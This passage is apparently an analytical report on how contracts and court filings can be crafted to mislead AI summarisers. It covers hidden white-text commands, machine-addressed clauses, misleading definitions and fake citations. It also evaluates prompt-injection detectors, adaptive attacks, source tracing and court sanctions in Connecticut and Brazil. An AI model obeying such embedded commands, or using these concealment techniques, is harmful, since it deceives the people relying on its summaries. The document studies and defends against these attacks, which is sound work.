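The human judges did no better than chance, so human review is not a reliable defence either. Chen and colleagues suggest the models learned during training to associate references with good answers.

The reference mattered most when the answers were of similar quality. In a separate breakdown, it changed GPT-4's preference in 40% of close comparisons but only 4 to 9% of those where one answer was clearly better. For Claude 3 Opus, the rate in close comparisons was 55%. GPT-4's overall rate in the table is 66%, which is higher than its rate in either group, so the two sets of figures must have a different basis. The pattern within the breakdown still makes sense, since an irrelevant citation might help a slightly excessive liability cap pass as normal but would be less likely to do so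 for an outrageous one.

Newer models are good at spotting citations to cases that do not exist. Apurv Verma's August 2026 test of 14 model configurations, which Nogacki also describes, found that they caught 93 to 100% of them. When the case was real but the citation gave the wrong page, they caught 37 to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52 to 83% in briefs. A drafter who wanted a citation just for show would therefore be less likely to be caught if they cited a real source that does not support the clause.

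### Burdens split across definitions or buried in length

A drafter can also mislead a summariser without using instructions or praise, by splitting a burden across several provisions. Suppose a supplier's contract lets the customer leave "without paying any Charges". The definitions on page 2 exclude "Adjustments" from "Charges", and Schedule 3 sets an adjustment of $48,000. Each provision is accurate, but together they require the customer to pay $48,000 to leave. A summariser that gives "Charges" its everyday meaning will report that leaving is free.

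A careful person could work this out by looking up the capitalised terms in the definitions. That takes time and some familiarity with contracts, so the method misleads people as well as AI summarisers.

Roy Choudhury and colleagues included two relevant types of flaw in the same collection of contracts: inconsistent use of defined terms and broken links between clauses. When the flaw clashed with another part of the contract, the models' accuracy ranged from 32.2% to 50.4% for inconsistent terms and from 35.9% to 54.7% for broken links. These contracts contained mistakes, while the supplier's definitions are consistent, so a model that looks for contradictions would find none. It has to apply the special meaning of "Charges" on page 2 to the exit clause, and the study did not test this.

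Length may make this harder. Nogacki cites research showing that models use information in the middle of a long text less well than information at the beginning or end. He also describes a study in which models answered legal questions less accurately when descriptions of beautiful scenery were inserted between the question and the facts. The researchers predicted that filler on the same topic as the question would reduce accuracy more. If they are right, 40 pages of ordinary boilerplate could help conceal a fee even if no sentence in it is suspicious.

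Position matters for steering text too. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, instructions had more influence at the beginning of a research paper, and repeating them added little. A drafter could use this by putting the generous-sounding exit clause on the first page, where a customer would also expect to find a good selling point.

### The thesis of "contractual steganography"

Nogacki proposed the term "contractual steganography" in December 2025 for visible, accurate legal wording crafted to distort an AI review without making a human suspicious. Steganography usually means hiding the existence of a message, but here only the wording's effect on the model is hidden.

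He now divides document manipulation into four steps: hidden commands, hidden preferences, visible preferences, and visible signals such as citations and flattering descriptions. He argues that each step is harder to detect and punish than the one before. His example of a visible preference is a request that anyone interpreting a clause recognise it as a standard allocation of risk. A person would take this for padding, but he thinks a model might treat it as part of its task.

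Nogacki has corrected several of his original claims. He had written that every favourable phrase mathematically reduces the attention a model can give to warning signs. He now calls this an overstatement, because how a model distributes attention does not by itself determine which way it will err. He has also withdrawn a prediction that Gemini would give more optimistic contract assessments than Claude. The study behind it, by Selin Şaşal and Özgü Can, tested resistance to harmful prompts, not document analysis, and used a light version of Gemini. He also deleted a claim about an experiment that the study did not contain.

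He is also open about the main gap. When he wrote the article, in or after September 2026, he knew of no controlled experiment on whether visible preferences work in contracts, and he calls the idea his hypothesis. The evidence he draws on falls short in different ways:

| Study | Material | Steering text | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collu and colleagues | Research papers | Hidden in the document | Ratings |
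| Chen and colleagues | Answers to questions | Visible fake references | Preference between answers |
| Malhotra and Dawar | Court cases | Irrelevant expert opinions and slanted wording | Verdicts |
| Devadiga and Lakshman | Legal questions, some on contract clauses | Pressure from the user | Abandoned answers |
| Roy Choudhury and colleagues | Contracts | None, only planted flaws | Detection of flaws |

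Heimann and colleagues came closer by placing visible steering clauses in real commercial contracts, but they measured whether screening tools flag the clauses, not whether the clauses change a summary. They also left out plain false statements.

The case for visible preferences is weaker than the case for visible signals. It rests mainly on an experiment by Collu and colleagues in which the hidden preferences carried a marker, which a contract clause would not. Their test without the marker suggests that the phrasing alone may achieve little. Nogacki acknowledges the difference but replies that a marker is not always necessary. Collu and colleagues report some successes without one, but these included a false suicide threat that distracted the model from its review and a 155-word command, neither of which resembles a mild request in a contract.

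There is more evidence for visible signals, because Chen's references and Malhotra and Dawar's wording worked without any marker. But both experiments asked for a judgement, so the most plausible version of the thesis is only that favourable wording makes a borderline clause look acceptable to a model that has to assess it. Nogacki himself recommends asking about specific clauses instead of the whole contract. The owner could ask for every payment that could fall due on leaving, since the answer can be checked against the text.

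Researchers could test directly whether visible wording steers a summary by adding a steering sentence to one copy of a contract and a neutral sentence of the same length to another, then counting how often summaries of each copy mention the exit fee. The neutral sentence matters because any added text might change a summary slightly.

### Manipulation, advocacy and true description

Even a clear result would leave a problem, because steering is often legitimate. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Persuadability and LLMs as Legal Decision Tools*, point out that legal decisions have to respond to the parties' arguments. A model that good arguments never persuaded would be useless for that work. It is hard to make models respond to reasons but not to mere rhetoric, and a sentence in a contract can contain both.

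Reading a contract differs from judging a dispute, because the owner wants to know the terms and has not asked the supplier to argue for them. But some statements in a contract help readers interpret it. Parties use introductory paragraphs to explain the purpose of a deal, and a clause described as standard may well be standard. As Nogacki says, a model that ignored all such language would be bad at analysing ordinary documents.

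Openness about minor drawbacks can steer a summary, just as flattery can. *Are We There Yet?* (2024) examined the sections in which researchers state the limitations of their own work, and found that AI reviewers relied on these sections much more than human reviewers did. Researchers could therefore list trivial weaknesses and expect the AI review to present them as the main ones. A supplier could similarly include a box headed "Important costs" that listed a $25 late-payment fee and a charge for paper invoices. Everything in the box would be true, and a customer might appreciate the candour, but a short summary might include these small charges and omit the $48,000.

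Some cases are easier to judge than others. If a contract claims that the customer's lawyer approved a term, the customer knows whether that is true. It is hard to imagine an honest purpose for a command telling AI systems to omit exit charges. A claim that a fee reflects market practice is harder to judge, because it requires evidence about the market and reasonable people may disagree about what counts as normal.

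Nogacki suggests removing the padding and comparing the model's assessments of the two versions. A large difference would show that the padding affects the model, as long as the edit removed nothing important, which he thinks a lawyer should check. It would not show intent, because an AI drafting tool may have added the padding simply because similar phrases appear in so many contracts.

The drafter's files would provide better evidence of purpose. If they showed that the supplier had run several versions of the exit clause through popular summarisers and kept the one whose summaries left out the fee, an innocent explanation would be hard to believe. The owner is unlikely to see those files without a lawsuit.

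## How well technical defences work

A reader cannot see the drafter's files before signing, so protection at that stage has to come from the summariser and the software around it. These can provide four defences. Software can read the image of each page instead of the stored text. A detection model can screen the text for manipulation. The model that writes the summary may be trained to put the user's instructions above anything in the document. Software can also trace each claim in the summary back to a clause.

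| Defence | Hidden text (version B) | Machine-addressed clause (version C) | Misleading visible terms (version D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the page image | Stops most of it | No effect | No effect |
| Detectors | Catch some commands, but not counterfeit clauses | Catch few or nearly all, depending on the model | Catch some claims of prior approval, but little else |
| Ranking instructions | Weakens commands, but not counterfeit clauses | Weakens them | No effect |
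| Tracing claims to clauses | Works if the quotations come from the page image | Exposes claims that no clause supports | Exposes some false claims, but not omissions |

### Reading the page image

Reading each page as an image, with OCR or a multimodal model, removes white letters, text beyond the edge of the page and false entries in a font's character table, because none of them changes the image. Heimann and colleagues also say hidden text should be dealt with when the document is read, though they did not test a remedy.

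A toolmaker could stop there and discard the stored text. The small firm's owner would then get a summary of the visible contract but no warning that the supplier had hidden anything. Comparing the two texts would provide that warning, but it is harder because honest files also contain many mismatches. Heimann's team checked 120 contracts from each of two collections for words that extraction had broken up, such as "Govern ment", and found such words in 90% of one sample and 100% of the other. A tool that reported every difference would therefore flag nearly every contract.

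Ignoring spaces would remove much of this noise, but wrong characters would remain. At the rate the DAISY Consortium found, about one per 400 words, a 6,000-word contract would have around 15 of them. The tool cannot ignore every small difference, because $48,000 and $18,000 differ by one digit. A sensible comparison would probably ignore wrong letters in ordinary words but report any difference in a number, a name or a word like "not". Tritium's font check avoids the problem by testing the font instead of the page, but it catches only deceptions that use the font.

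Images also have weaknesses. Very pale grey text may be invisible to a person but legible to OCR. Software often shrinks an image before passing it to a model, and the smaller version can differ from the one on the reader's screen. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), a paper on attacks against AI agents that use web pages, cites a 2025 post by the security company Trail of Bits about using image scaling to attack working AI products.

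An owner whose summariser extracts text can get much of this protection by printing the contract, scanning it and uploading the scan, while keeping the original file unchanged as evidence.

### Eleven detectors and 1,193 contracts

Most detectors are small models that score a passage for how much it resembles prompt injection. Developers built them mainly for chat, where a command in pasted text is suspicious. Contracts are full of commands, but the first published false positive rate for these detectors on contracts came only in November 2026, from Heimann and two colleagues at Ivo, a company that sells AI contract review.

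Researchers tested eleven detectors that anyone can download. The clean documents were 683 private commercial contracts from a contract-review service and 510 public contracts that companies had filed with the US securities regulator. The researchers split each contract into chunks, usually of 512 tokens, and counted the contract as flagged if any chunk scored above 0.5, the makers' default threshold. They treated every flag on these unmodified contracts as a false alarm.

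The detection test used 60 contracts from each collection, with test passages inserted one at a time. Nine passages were instructions to AI reviewers, and three were claims that someone had already settled the matter. The other two were harmless controls, an ordinary clause about sending notices and a request to include the contract's effective date.

The team compared each altered contract with its own original, because some detectors give certain contracts high scores regardless of the inserted text. The paired score is roughly the chance that the altered copy scores higher than the original, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect detection would give 1. A good detector should have a paired score near 1 for the nine instructions and near 0.5 for the controls.

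| Detector | False positives, private contracts | False positives, public contracts | Paired score, instructions (private) | Paired score, harmless controls (private) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.513 | 0.550 |
| ProtectAI v1 | 0.59% | 2.35% | 0.504 | 0.500 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 1.02% | 0.20% | 0.729 | 0.625 |
| Wolf Defender | 4.98% | 4.12% | 0.648 | 0.442 |
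| PIGuard | 8.64% | 11.96% | 0.700 | 0.533 |
| Horizon Labs | 15.37% | 11.76% | 0.898 | 0.833 |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 17.42% | 6.08% | 0.702 | 0.546 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 60.61% | 42.55% | 0.369 | 0.358 |
| TestSavant | 78.62% | 78.04% | 0.476 | 0.442 |
| deepset | 91.36% | 100.00% | 0.828 | 0.717 |
| DistilBERT | 92.39% | 100.00% | 0.681 | 0.354 |

The smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 raised no false alarms, but only because it hardly ever flags anything. Horizon Labs trained its detector specifically on attacks in documents, and the detector has the highest paired score. But it also scores 0.833 on the harmless insertions, so it reacts mostly to any edit to the contract. The second version of ProtectAI's detector wrongly flagged about a hundred times as many private contracts as the first.

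Heimann's team also set the detectors to a false-alarm rate of about 1%. The best one then caught 31.5% of the manipulated public contracts and 38.0% of the private ones.

For comparison, the team wrote five simple search patterns for stock phrases that tell a model to disregard its instructions. The patterns caught 22.2% of the manipulated contracts, and wrongly flagged two of the 683 private contracts and none of the public ones. Two of the nine instructions are direct overrides of this kind, and 22.2% is two-ninths, so the patterns presumably caught those two every time and missed the rest. Even so, no detector caught more without also raising more false alarms.

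Long contracts make false alarms worse, because a single bad chunk is enough to flag the whole document. If each clean chunk had the same independent chance of a false alarm, the rate for a contract of *n* chunks would be

contract rate = 1 − (1 − chunk rate)^*n*.

A typical contract in the study had 13 chunks. At that length, a chunk rate of 0.7% would produce a contract rate of 8.7%, close to PIGuard's result. The longest private contract had 358 chunks, and a contract of that length would be flagged 92% of the time at the same chunk rate. The formula assumes that chunks are independent, which real chunks are not, but it shows why a party with long contracts could face constant suspicion for reasons unrelated to manipulation.

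### Phrasing and function

Heimann and colleagues then looked for the reasons behind these results. They built 504 sentences by combining six purposes (five harmful and one harmless), two addressees ("you" or an AI system), "must" or "shall", three openings and seven topics. This let them change one feature while holding the others fixed.

How a sentence opened affected detection most, and what it asked for mattered much less. Putting a stock chat-style override in front of a sentence raised the average score from the larger Prompt Guard 2 by 0.900, from 0.038. Wolf Defender had the widest gap between harmful and harmless sentences of the eleven detectors, flagging the harmful ones 27.9 percentage points more often. Horizon Labs' detector flagged the harmless ones slightly more often.

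Seven of the eleven detectors rated a sentence less suspicious when it named an AI system than when it said "you". For contracts, the ratings should be the other way round, because clauses normally address the parties and rarely address software. The detectors may rate sentences this way because attacks in chat tend to address the model directly as "you".

Some detectors also depend on particular wording. PIGuard flagged 60.7% of sentences that told a reviewer to leave something out, but at most 21.4% of those with any other harmful purpose. PIGuard and the first ProtectAI detector did much worse on new instructions that another model, GPT-6 Astra Light, wrote without seeing the originals, so they had apparently learned phrases rather than the purpose behind them.

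Detectors can miss even a familiar attack when other text surrounds it. The first ProtectAI detector recognised three of the four chat-style instructions when it received them alone, but flagged only 2% of the contracts containing those three. Detectors that passed most clean contracts generally missed instructions in contract language, even in isolation. A supplier writing a machine-addressed clause would naturally use contract language, so these detectors are weakest against the most likely form of version C.

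Toolmakers cannot reliably choose a detector by testing several on one sample task, because the ranking can change with the subject of the inserted passages. When researchers changed that subject from service levels to confidentiality, the paired score for the second version of ProtectAI's detector rose from 0.369 to 0.765, while the score for deepset's fell from 0.828 to 0.631.

### Using a general model to screen

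A general-purpose model can screen for manipulation if its prompt explains what counts as manipulation. Heimann and colleagues told two Claude models to judge a passage by whom it was addressing and what effect it would have, and to count it as manipulation only if it met both criteria. The models were Opus 4.8, a leading model at the time, and the cheaper Haiku 4.5.

Opus had a perfect paired score on both collections and raised no false alarms. Haiku scored 0.982 on the private contracts and 0.969 on the public ones, but it usually flagged the harmless request for an effective date. In the two-stage design, Haiku screens everything and Opus checks only what Haiku flags.

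| Screening method | False positives, private contracts | Recall | Harmless date request flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku alone | 1.67% | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| Haiku, counting only flags with at least 95% confidence | 0.53% | 84.4% | 65.0% |
| Haiku, then Opus | 0.00% | 90.0% | 0.0% |

Using Opus for everything cost 6.5 times as much as the two-stage design, which cost only 0.02 cents more per contract than Haiku alone. Cost is therefore a poor reason for a toolmaker to skip screening, although the team did not measure how much delay the extra step adds.

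The prompted models also caught some claims of prior approval, which the eleven detectors missed almost entirely. Haiku caught more of them than Opus, which applied the definition too strictly. The second stage can only remove flags, so the combined system should miss every such claim that Opus rejects. A toolmaker might do better to show the reader Haiku's flags for these claims.

Only the prompted models received the definition of manipulation, which came from the same team that wrote the test passages, and this gave them an advantage. The conclusion also suits a company that sells contract review. However, the team published its passages and prompts and used a public collection, so a sceptic can repeat much of the work. A larger gap is that nobody rewrote the instructions after seeing which ones the models caught, as a determined drafter would.

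### What a flag is worth

Even a very low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms if manipulation is rare. Let *p* be the share of contracts that a drafter has manipulated, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate. The share of flagged contracts that are truly manipulated is

*rp* ÷ (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Suppose one contract in 1,000 is manipulated and screening has a recall of 90%. Among 100,000 contracts, it would catch 90 of the 100 manipulated ones. The number of false alarms depends on what share of the other 99,900 it wrongly flags.

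| True false positive rate | False alarms | Genuine flags | Share of flags that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 90 | All |
| 0.44% | about 440 | 90 | About 1 in 6 |
| 8.64% (PIGuard's rate) | about 8,630 | 90 | About 1 in 97 |

The second row is there because a test with no false alarms does not prove that the rate is zero. If the true rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 683 clean contracts is (1 − *f*)^683. That chance falls to 5% when *f* is about 0.44%, so any rate up to that level is reasonably compatible with seeing none. The last row assumes 90% recall, which PIGuard would not reach.

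The perfect result may also rest on fewer contracts than 683. Heimann and colleagues say their false positive rates cover every contract in each collection, but Haiku's rates, 1.67% and 5.00%, match one and three contracts out of 60 and no whole number out of 683 or 510. If the Claude models screened only 60 clean contracts from each collection, the true rate could be as high as 4.9%, and at that rate only about one flag in 55 would be genuine.

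The one-in-1,000 figure is an assumption, and the team knew of few documented cases from which to estimate the real rate. If one contract in 100 were manipulated, about two-thirds of the flags would be correct at a false positive rate of 0.44%.

For the owner of a small firm, a false alarm is easy to dismiss if the tool shows the suspicious sentence, because most people could see within seconds that a request to include the effective date is harmless. A company that screens thousands of contracts has a bigger problem, because staff who find 96 false alarms for every real one will stop checking. Heimann's team recommends that a flag alert a person rather than block the review, but warns that frequent false alarms weaken this safeguard too. Ignoring a flag may also hurt the reader in a later dispute.

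### Ranking the user above the document

The next defence is to train the model that writes the summary. Developers reward it for following the toolmaker and the user when a document's instructions conflict with theirs. This changes the model itself, unlike a warning in the prompt, which failed when Collu and colleagues tried it.

Laboratories now report high resistance to prompt injection. In *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, Cross (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection in OpenAI's October results. A manipulated contract is a form of indirect injection, and about one in 35 indirect attempts still succeeded.

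The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, calls the model the company's most robust yet on Gray Swan's benchmark.

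Defences have improved considerably over the year, but they still often fail in some settings. In February, VentureBeat reported on tests of Opus 4.6 controlling a computer through its graphical interface. Without extra safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards lowered that 78.6% only to 57.1%. The same model resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, so a score from one setting is a poor guide to another.

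The number of attempts matters even though the supplier sends only one contract, because the supplier can first test many versions of a clause in private on a popular summariser and send the one that works.

Gray Swan's 37 scenarios involve irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or moving money. Leaving one fee out of a summary is a much less alarming request, and a model that refuses to email someone's private messages might still omit the fee. Some of the protection also works only on actions. Anthropic uses one layer to inspect incoming content for instructions and another to block dangerous actions. When the owner asks for a summary, the second layer has nothing to block, because the harm is in the text of the answer.

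Ranking instructions by priority can help against the commands in versions B and C, but not against a counterfeit clause or a misleading definition, because those contain no instructions.

### Attackers who adapt

Many published scores come from fixed lists of attacks, and they can fall sharply when someone designs an attack to beat a specific defence. An outside firm recorded no successful attacks on Anthropic's coding tool in 72 scenarios, but Heaton (2026) reports in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* that one researcher's targeted attack then succeeded roughly 60 to 80% of the time in a small sample.

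*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on several defences. The fixed attacks used set templates, while the adaptive attacks changed their wording based on how the defended system responded. On Qwen3-4B, a small model, the best fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the best adaptive attack 41.8%. The strongest defences against fixed attacks included PIGuard, one of the eleven detectors in the contract study, and MetaSecAlign, which trains the model itself. Adaptive attacks on this group succeeded up to 50.0% of the time.

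Earlier work had found even larger failures. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), Zhan and colleagues got past all eight defences they tested in 2025, with success rates above 50%. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr and colleagues, reported success rates above 90% against most of the twelve defences it tested. *Beyond Pattern Matching* argues that improving one detector on a fixed benchmark usually doesn't make it harder for an adaptive attacker to evade, and recommends combining signals that work in different ways. For example, a system could read the page image and also prompt a model to screen the text, because a phrase that gets past the text screen doesn't affect the image check.

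Better models also help attackers. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), by a Google DeepMind team, found that stronger models can write more complex attacks. It concludes that prompt injection is "quite far from solved" even though models have almost reached the top score on some benchmarks, and it advises against relying on training alone. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, although the company has a commercial interest in showing that such attacks work.

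An adaptive attacker needs feedback, which a supplier can get from any public summariser but less easily from a customer's private screening system. The supplier may not even know which tool the customer uses. These tests also mostly concern harmful actions or leaked secrets, so their success rates do not predict how often a supplier could cause a false summary. They still give reason to doubt that the two-stage design would keep its 90% recall against a supplier who had practised on it.

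*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine differently defended systems against an AI attacker that tried to extract secrets over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one defence that held was ordinary code that checked each answer before the user received it, and it allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

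That check was easy because the code had the secrets and only had to search the answer for them. Checking a contract summary is harder because nobody has a list of all the ways it can be false. But code can check whether a quotation in the summary appears in the contract.

### Tracing each claim to a clause

Source tracing makes the summariser attach a quotation to every claim. Code then checks whether the quotation appears in the contract, and if it does, a person or a second model decides whether it supports the claim. Heimann and colleagues recommend this kind of check for plain false statements, which contain no instruction for a detector to find, but did not test it.

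The first step is dependable as long as the code searches the right text. If it searches the text layer, a hidden clause granting free exit will pass, because the words are in the file. Quotations have to come from the page image to expose version B. Against version C, tracing works well when a command makes the summariser report something no clause supports. It works less well against a clause that tells AI systems to cite one section as their only source, because the summariser can obey and still provide a genuine quotation.

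Deciding whether a quotation supports a claim is harder. In version D, the summary might say that leaving is free and accurately quote the promise that the customer may go "without paying any Charges", even though the definitions exclude the $48,000 adjustment from "Charges". A false statement on page 2 causes the same problem, because the summary can quote it as support. The checker would have to follow every defined term and cross-reference, and Yadav and Gurugubelli's results suggest that models often get the details wrong even after finding the right clause.

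People may not do the checking either, and TermSight's links to the source did not measurably improve its users' understanding.

Tracing also starts from what the summary contains, so it cannot find a fee that the summary leaves out. Software could partly fill this gap by listing every sum of money on the contract's pages and showing the owner any that the summary does not mention. The owner would then see the $48,000 in versions B, C and D. A supplier could still avoid the list by replacing the figure with a formula, such as the total of all monthly payments left in the three-year term.

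## What courts have done about instructions hidden in filings

When software fails to catch a supplier's misleading text, the customer has to rely on the law. So far, courts have dealt with hidden instructions in litigants' court filings.

In November 2025, the Louisiana appeals judge Scott Schlegel asked in *Are We Reading the Same Brief?* whether a litigant might put text in a file that only the court's software would read. Judges and clerks were starting to use AI to summarise filings. With such text in the file, the summary might lean towards one side's argument, or an automated check might pass a defective filing. Schlegel called this a thought exercise and hoped it would prove unnecessary. By August 2026, judges in Brazil and Connecticut had penalised people for hiding text in this way.

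### Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group

Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, sued New York Bariatric Group in Connecticut in October 2025, alleging privacy violations and discrimination. He asked for a default, a ruling against a party that has failed to respond properly, and the clerk refused. On 24 July 2026 he filed a new motion for default. Under the heading and again at the end, he included instructions in tiny white type for any AI model reviewing the document to make its output agree with the filing and to work towards reversing the clerk's refusal. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) reproduces the text.

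The court found the hidden text without detection software. Its order, quoted in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026), explained that two of Elliott's filings seemed to have more white space than his others. Looking for white space would not have exposed an altered font. Koebler puts the hidden type at three points and other commentators at four, but Judge Walter Spader's decision describes it only as "tiny-point".

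The court ordered Elliott to explain himself and warned him about concealing text. His next filing had more hidden text, this time nonsense. On the morning of the hearing he filed two more documents, one with a hidden greeting and the other with a hidden video link. He told Spader that he had been auditing the court's AI systems as a dutiful citizen, because some of its orders contained only the word "DENIED" and he wanted to know whether anyone was reading his filings. He said the later messages were a joke, but Spader did not believe him.

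Elliott defended the audit again in an email to Koebler, arguing that if the court had no AI reviewer, nobody would discover the instruction, and if it had one, the instruction would reveal it. But a harmless marker, such as a request to include an odd word in any summary, would also have revealed an AI reviewer, whereas Elliott's text asked for the ruling that the clerk had already refused him.

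The Connecticut courts do not use AI to review filings, so the hidden text had no effect on any ruling. Spader penalised Elliott anyway, writing that "the wrong lies in the attempt." *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes the decision at length. Spader reasoned that the court and the opponent both receive a filing and must be able to trust that what they see is what the filer wrote. He also took the concealment as evidence of malicious purpose, since Elliott could have addressed any AI reader in words that everyone could see and answer.

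Spader compared the hidden text to an ex parte communication, a message that one party sends to the decision-maker without the other party's knowledge, so the other party cannot respond. He asked readers to imagine a party having an automated agent secretly contact a juror during a trial. The comparison helps explain why it was no excuse that the hidden text failed, since secretly writing to a juror is wrong even if the juror never opens the letter.

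*AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) describes this as apparently the first US decision to penalise a prompt injection aimed at a court. No American precedent directly addressed the issue, so Spader relied on the court's inherent authority over its own proceedings, the duty of candour, and the good-faith certification that Connecticut requires from all filers. Two months earlier, in *Tov Realty LLC v. Suarez*, the state's Supreme Court had penalised a lawyer over citations that an AI tool had made up. Spader treated Elliott's case as different because Elliott had acted deliberately.

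The penalty was mild. Elliott now has to file on paper, in person, instead of electronically, but his lawsuit continues. The penalty fits what he did, because a sheet of paper has no text layer in which to hide instructions.

### The Brazilian cases

Spader also cited a judgment of 12 May 2026 from a labour court in Parauapebas, in the Brazilian state of Pará. He had read it in a translation by Google's Gemini. A worker was claiming about R$842,500, and the worker's two lawyers had put a sentence in the complaint in white text on a white background. In it, they told artificial intelligence to contest the petition superficially and not to challenge the documents, whatever other command it received. Sagin reproduces the sentence in *Quando a petição vira armadilha*.

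The wording of the instruction suggests that it targeted the defendant's AI, since it is the defendant who would contest a petition, though commentators tend to describe it as an attack on the court's AI. The lawyers seem to have expected the other side to ask a chatbot to draft a defence from the complaint. If so, the case is closer than Elliott's to a manipulated contract, where the drafter wants to mislead the other party's tool. The defendant never filed a defence, so the instruction had no effect.

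The judge fined the lawyers 10% of the amount in dispute, about R$84,250 (roughly US$16,000), payable to the federal government. He also reported them to the bar and to the regional labour court's disciplinary office. The procedural code allows a fine of up to 20% but normally leaves the discipline of lawyers to the bar. The judge reasoned that this protection covers lawyers representing a client, not those who sabotage the justice system. Like Spader, he required no proof of harm, because in his view the offence was complete when the lawyers filed the document containing the command. *Justiça dos EUA cita caso brasileiro sobre tentativa de manipular inteligência artificial* (Sofia, 2026) still gave the fine as R$84,000 in mid-October, though an appeal could have been pending.

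Accounts differ on who found the hidden sentence. Brazil's labour courts use Galileu, an AI tool that helps judges and their staff draft rulings. Lee and Wood (2026), in *The Court Prompt Injection Was the Harmless One*, say Galileu flagged the text before the model processed it. Sagin says the judge found it after noticing irregularities in the document and changing the colour of the type.

A later ruling by the labour appeal court for Bahia, the TRT da 5ª Região, gives a first-hand account of Galileu detecting a hidden instruction. A lawyer appealing on behalf of a motorcycle courier had added a sentence in white text below his name, ordering the reader to grant every request in the appeal. Galileu raised an alert for "anomalous imperative behaviour" and highlighted two words of the sentence. Staff then pasted the document into Word, where the rest became visible, and the court's technology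 department confirmed the finding. The hidden sentence was a direct command, so the case does not show that Galileu would notice a counterfeit contract clause.

The court fined the lawyer 10% of the value of the claim plus R$30,000, and referred him to the bar, the federal police and federal prosecutors. The judge who wrote the ruling wanted the courier to share the fines, but her two colleagues outvoted her because the courier had played no part in hiding the sentence. The court disregarded the hidden sentence, decided the appeal on the evidence and awarded the courier overtime.

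Other Brazilian courts have imposed smaller penalties. *Caso inédito* (PB Agora, 2026) reports that an appeal judge in Paraíba refused in June to suspend fines of R$32,800 against a lawyer. The issue reached the country's Supreme Court in September, when two justices voted to fine a lawyer. *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado* (Macia, 2026) reports that the lawyer admitted the tactic and blamed "anguish". On 1 October one of those justices, Alexandre de Moraes, fined a lawyer, possibly the same one, R$5,000. *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema* (Pontes, 2026) reports that this lawyer was defending a man accused over the attacks on government buildings in January 2023.

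### Rules about output and rules about input

Connecticut had adopted rules on AI only months before Elliott's motion. The judges who wrote them were worried about invented citations, so the rules require people who use AI to prepare a filing to verify what it produces. A litigant could do that and still hide a command in the filing. Spader pointed out that such rules deal with a tool's output, whereas Elliott had manipulated the input to someone else's tool.

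Lee and Wood see the same gap in most workplace AI policies. They also describe an attack that did not involve a court. In December 2025, researchers at PromptArmor hid text disguised as a witness quotation in a document, then gave the document to Vincent, an AI assistant from the legal research company vLex. When they asked Vincent for the document's quotations, a fake login page appeared that would have sent a user's password to an attacker. vLex has since fixed the flaw.

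In a contract dispute, a rule about output would put the burden on the owner of the small firm, who used the tool and so should have checked the summary against the contract. A rule about input would put it on the supplier for putting the text in the file.

Lee and Wood correctly warn that a reviewer cannot tell from the output whose instructions the model followed. But the owner can avoid relying on a wrong summary without knowing why it is wrong. The owner would find the $48,000 fee by reading Schedule 3, even if nobody found the hidden text. A court could therefore blame the supplier for corrupting the summary and still ask why the owner did not check it.

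### How far the rulings reach contracts

None of these rulings concerns a contract, and Bush and Gray, who discuss hidden instructions in litigation, hiring and patent applications, cite no contract case. As far as the published commentary shows, no court has ruled on a contract that misled a summariser. Bush and Gray think that people who are not lawyers could face fraud claims over hidden instructions. Spader warned that any incoming document could corrupt a tool's output, and the law-firm blog Alston Privacy applies his advice to documents from business counterparties. These are reasons to check a supplier's file, but they do not settle who bears the loss if nobody checks it.

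Some of Spader's reasoning would apply well to contracts. Two parties cannot agree on text that only one of them knows about, so a contract depends at least as much as a filing does on the reader seeing what the writer wrote. His inference from concealment would also help the owner, who could cite a sentence in white text telling AI models to report free cancellation as evidence that the supplier meant to mislead.

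The comparison with ex parte communication is less useful. Litigants have to argue in the open because a judge must be fair to both sides. A supplier owes no such openness to third parties and may lobby the owner in private, but it may not deceive the owner. Hiding a command in the contract is more like secretly paying the owner's interpreter to leave out the price.

The rulings also concern only hidden commands (version B), not misleading definitions or flattering descriptions (version D). Spader advised anyone who wanted to address an AI reader to do it visibly, and a machine-addressed clause (version C) is visible. He had in mind an argument that an opponent could answer, so he was hardly approving clauses that order a false report, but a supplier could still quote the passage in its own defence.

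The biggest difference is that courts can punish an attempt to protect their own proceedings, whether or not anyone has suffered a loss. Nobody supervises private negotiations in the same way. If the owner's summariser ignores the supplier's hidden command and reports the exit fee correctly, the supplier has behaved as badly as Elliott, but the owner has lost nothing and probably has no claim worth bringing. If the summary is false, the owner will usually have to show reliance, meaning that the firm signed because of what the summary said, and will also have to show that the hidden text caused the error.

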